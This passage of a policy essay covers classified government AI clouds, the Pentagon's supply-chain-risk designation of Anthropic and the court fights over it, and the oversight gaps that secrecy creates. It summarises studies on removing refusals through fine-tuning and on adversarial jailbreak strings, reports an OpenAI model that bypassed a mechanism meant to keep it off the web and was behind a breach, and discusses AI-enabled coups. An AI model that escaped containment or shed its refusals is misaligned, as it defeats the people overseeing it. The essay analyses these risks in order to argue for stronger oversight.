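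Trump called the accord "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it relies too heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wants legal liability and regulation instead. Londono (2026) is more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Such a law would help oversee the planned cloud only if it also covered agencies' own versions of the models.

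### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Few public rules restrict how an agency uses a model, so its contract with the developer matters a great deal. Anthropic tried to set limits through its contracts. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion.

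In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. When that period ended on 2 September, some of the classified work had yet to be moved.

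The government argues that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Eastman (2026), a commentator who sides with Hegseth, stresses in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that a company's restrictions could interfere with essential missions. Such restrictions also raise a democratic concern, because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say over an AI company's terms of service. A firm that can forbid autonomous weapons now could later demand something less popular.

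Anthropic argues that the government may buy from someone else but may not punish an American company for refusing a contract term by branding it a security risk. In its petition, Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other US companies could be punished in the same way.

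Much of the practical disagreement is about how much the word "lawful" rules out. Neither of Anthropic's limits simply repeats the law. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review. In a report released in 2023, the intelligence agencies acknowledged that they buy large amounts of commercial data, including sensitive information about Americans. They generally don't need a warrant to buy it. A model could combine these purchases into detailed profiles of millions of people, so an "any lawful use" clause might allow what many people would call mass surveillance. Congress could settle both questions for every supplier at once, which would be better than leaving them to contract talks.

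On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled two to one for the government, finding "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). The ruling was about a 2018 law on the security of government purchases and did not decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

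A federal court in California had instead ruled for Anthropic in August. According to the same law firm, the court found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different orders, so Anthropic is still shut out despite the California ruling.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the petition when Morse wrote on 20 November, and no later decision is known. While the exclusion lasts, contractors can't build Claude into the department's systems either, so Leidos and CoreWeave could not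 offer it to military customers.

### When the developer can't see its model

The government's worry about Anthropic's influence applies least to the kind of site that Leidos and CoreWeave propose. A developer can't remotely change or switch off a model at an air-gapped site. The developer could still shape the next version before delivery, but the agency could test that version and refuse it.

The same isolation removes most of the developer's ability to prevent misuse. On a commercial service, an AI company can look for dangerous patterns in how people use its model, block accounts and update its filters when someone gets around them. In a sealed facility, it can rely only on the refusals the model learned in training and on the contract, and it can't check whether anyone is following the contract.

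Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, sometimes by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then obeyed nearly any harmful request. Training on ordinary data with no harmful content also made it less safe, though to a lesser extent. The models are old, but the finding is directly relevant to the planned service, whose first listed feature includes fine-tuning. An agency that tested only the version it received would not know how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

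A developer could ask to have its own cleared staff inside the classified environment, or to receive regular reports on failures with the secret details removed. An agency has a practical reason to agree, because the developer knows the model best and can't fix faults it never hears about. With an open-weight model, the agency may have no such contract with the developer and would set nearly all the limits itself.

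### Does secrecy make AI safer?

Dedicated classified computing has safety advantages. Isolation makes a model's weights harder to steal, and it lets experts test models on dangerous knowledge that they can't discuss outside. From 2024 the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, tested Claude in a Top Secret environment to find out what it might reveal about building a bomb. The agency and Anthropic then developed a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, which made the commercial product safer without revealing government secrets. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

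Security inside a government programme still depends on people doing routine work. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general audited how several military organisations and contractors protected their AI data. Some had not reviewed their networks for unusual behaviour or set up their systems to produce the activity reports that auditing depends on.

An AI model can also break out of its isolation. Deutscher reports that one of OpenAI's models bypassed an internal mechanism that was supposed to keep it off the web, and was behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. Having no physical connection to the internet is a much stronger barrier than software. But an AI agent that misbehaves on a classified network can still read, alter or delete whatever its permissions allow, so limiting those permissions matters as much as isolating the network.

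The best-documented case of secret oversight is the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. A secret court supervised the programme from 2006, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about it. In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard. Internal checks caught the problem, but only after more than two and a half years. An NSA review later found that no single person there fully understood how the system fitted together. That is a good reason to name someone who must understand an AI system before it starts running.

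Outsiders could do very little until someone leaked classified documents. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a different surveillance law because Amnesty International's US branch and the other plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them. That June a contractor's employee, Edward Snowden, leaked an order from the phone records programme, along with many genuine secrets. The American Civil Liberties Union sued within a week, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the programme. Someone whom an AI system wrongly flagged on a classified cloud would face the same difficulty as Amnesty, because they could not learn of the mistake and so could not bring a case.

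Secrecy also keeps out researchers who might find technical faults. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used freely available models to work out strings of odd text, then used those strings to get answers that several companies' commercial chatbots were meant to refuse. Outsiders can run such tests on the public version of a model, but not on an agency's own copy. The government also has fewer testers of its own since May 2025, when Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half.

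The most serious worry is that AI could concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always needed many people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse or speak up, and that a small group could manage without them if AI did the work. The argument concerns much more capable and widespread systems than a first Leidos and CoreWeave site, where analysts would still ask the questions and check the answers. But even on a small cluster, each analyst or linguist whom a model replaces is one fewer person who might notice an unlawful task and report it.

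An agency could keep most of the safety benefit and lose less of the scrutiny by bringing in cleared evaluators from outside its chain of command and letting them take their findings to Congress. It could also publish statistics that don't reveal secrets, as ODNI already does for surveillance with yearly counts of targets and searches. A similar table for AI could list the number of models in use on classified systems, how many failed their tests, and how often an official switched one off.
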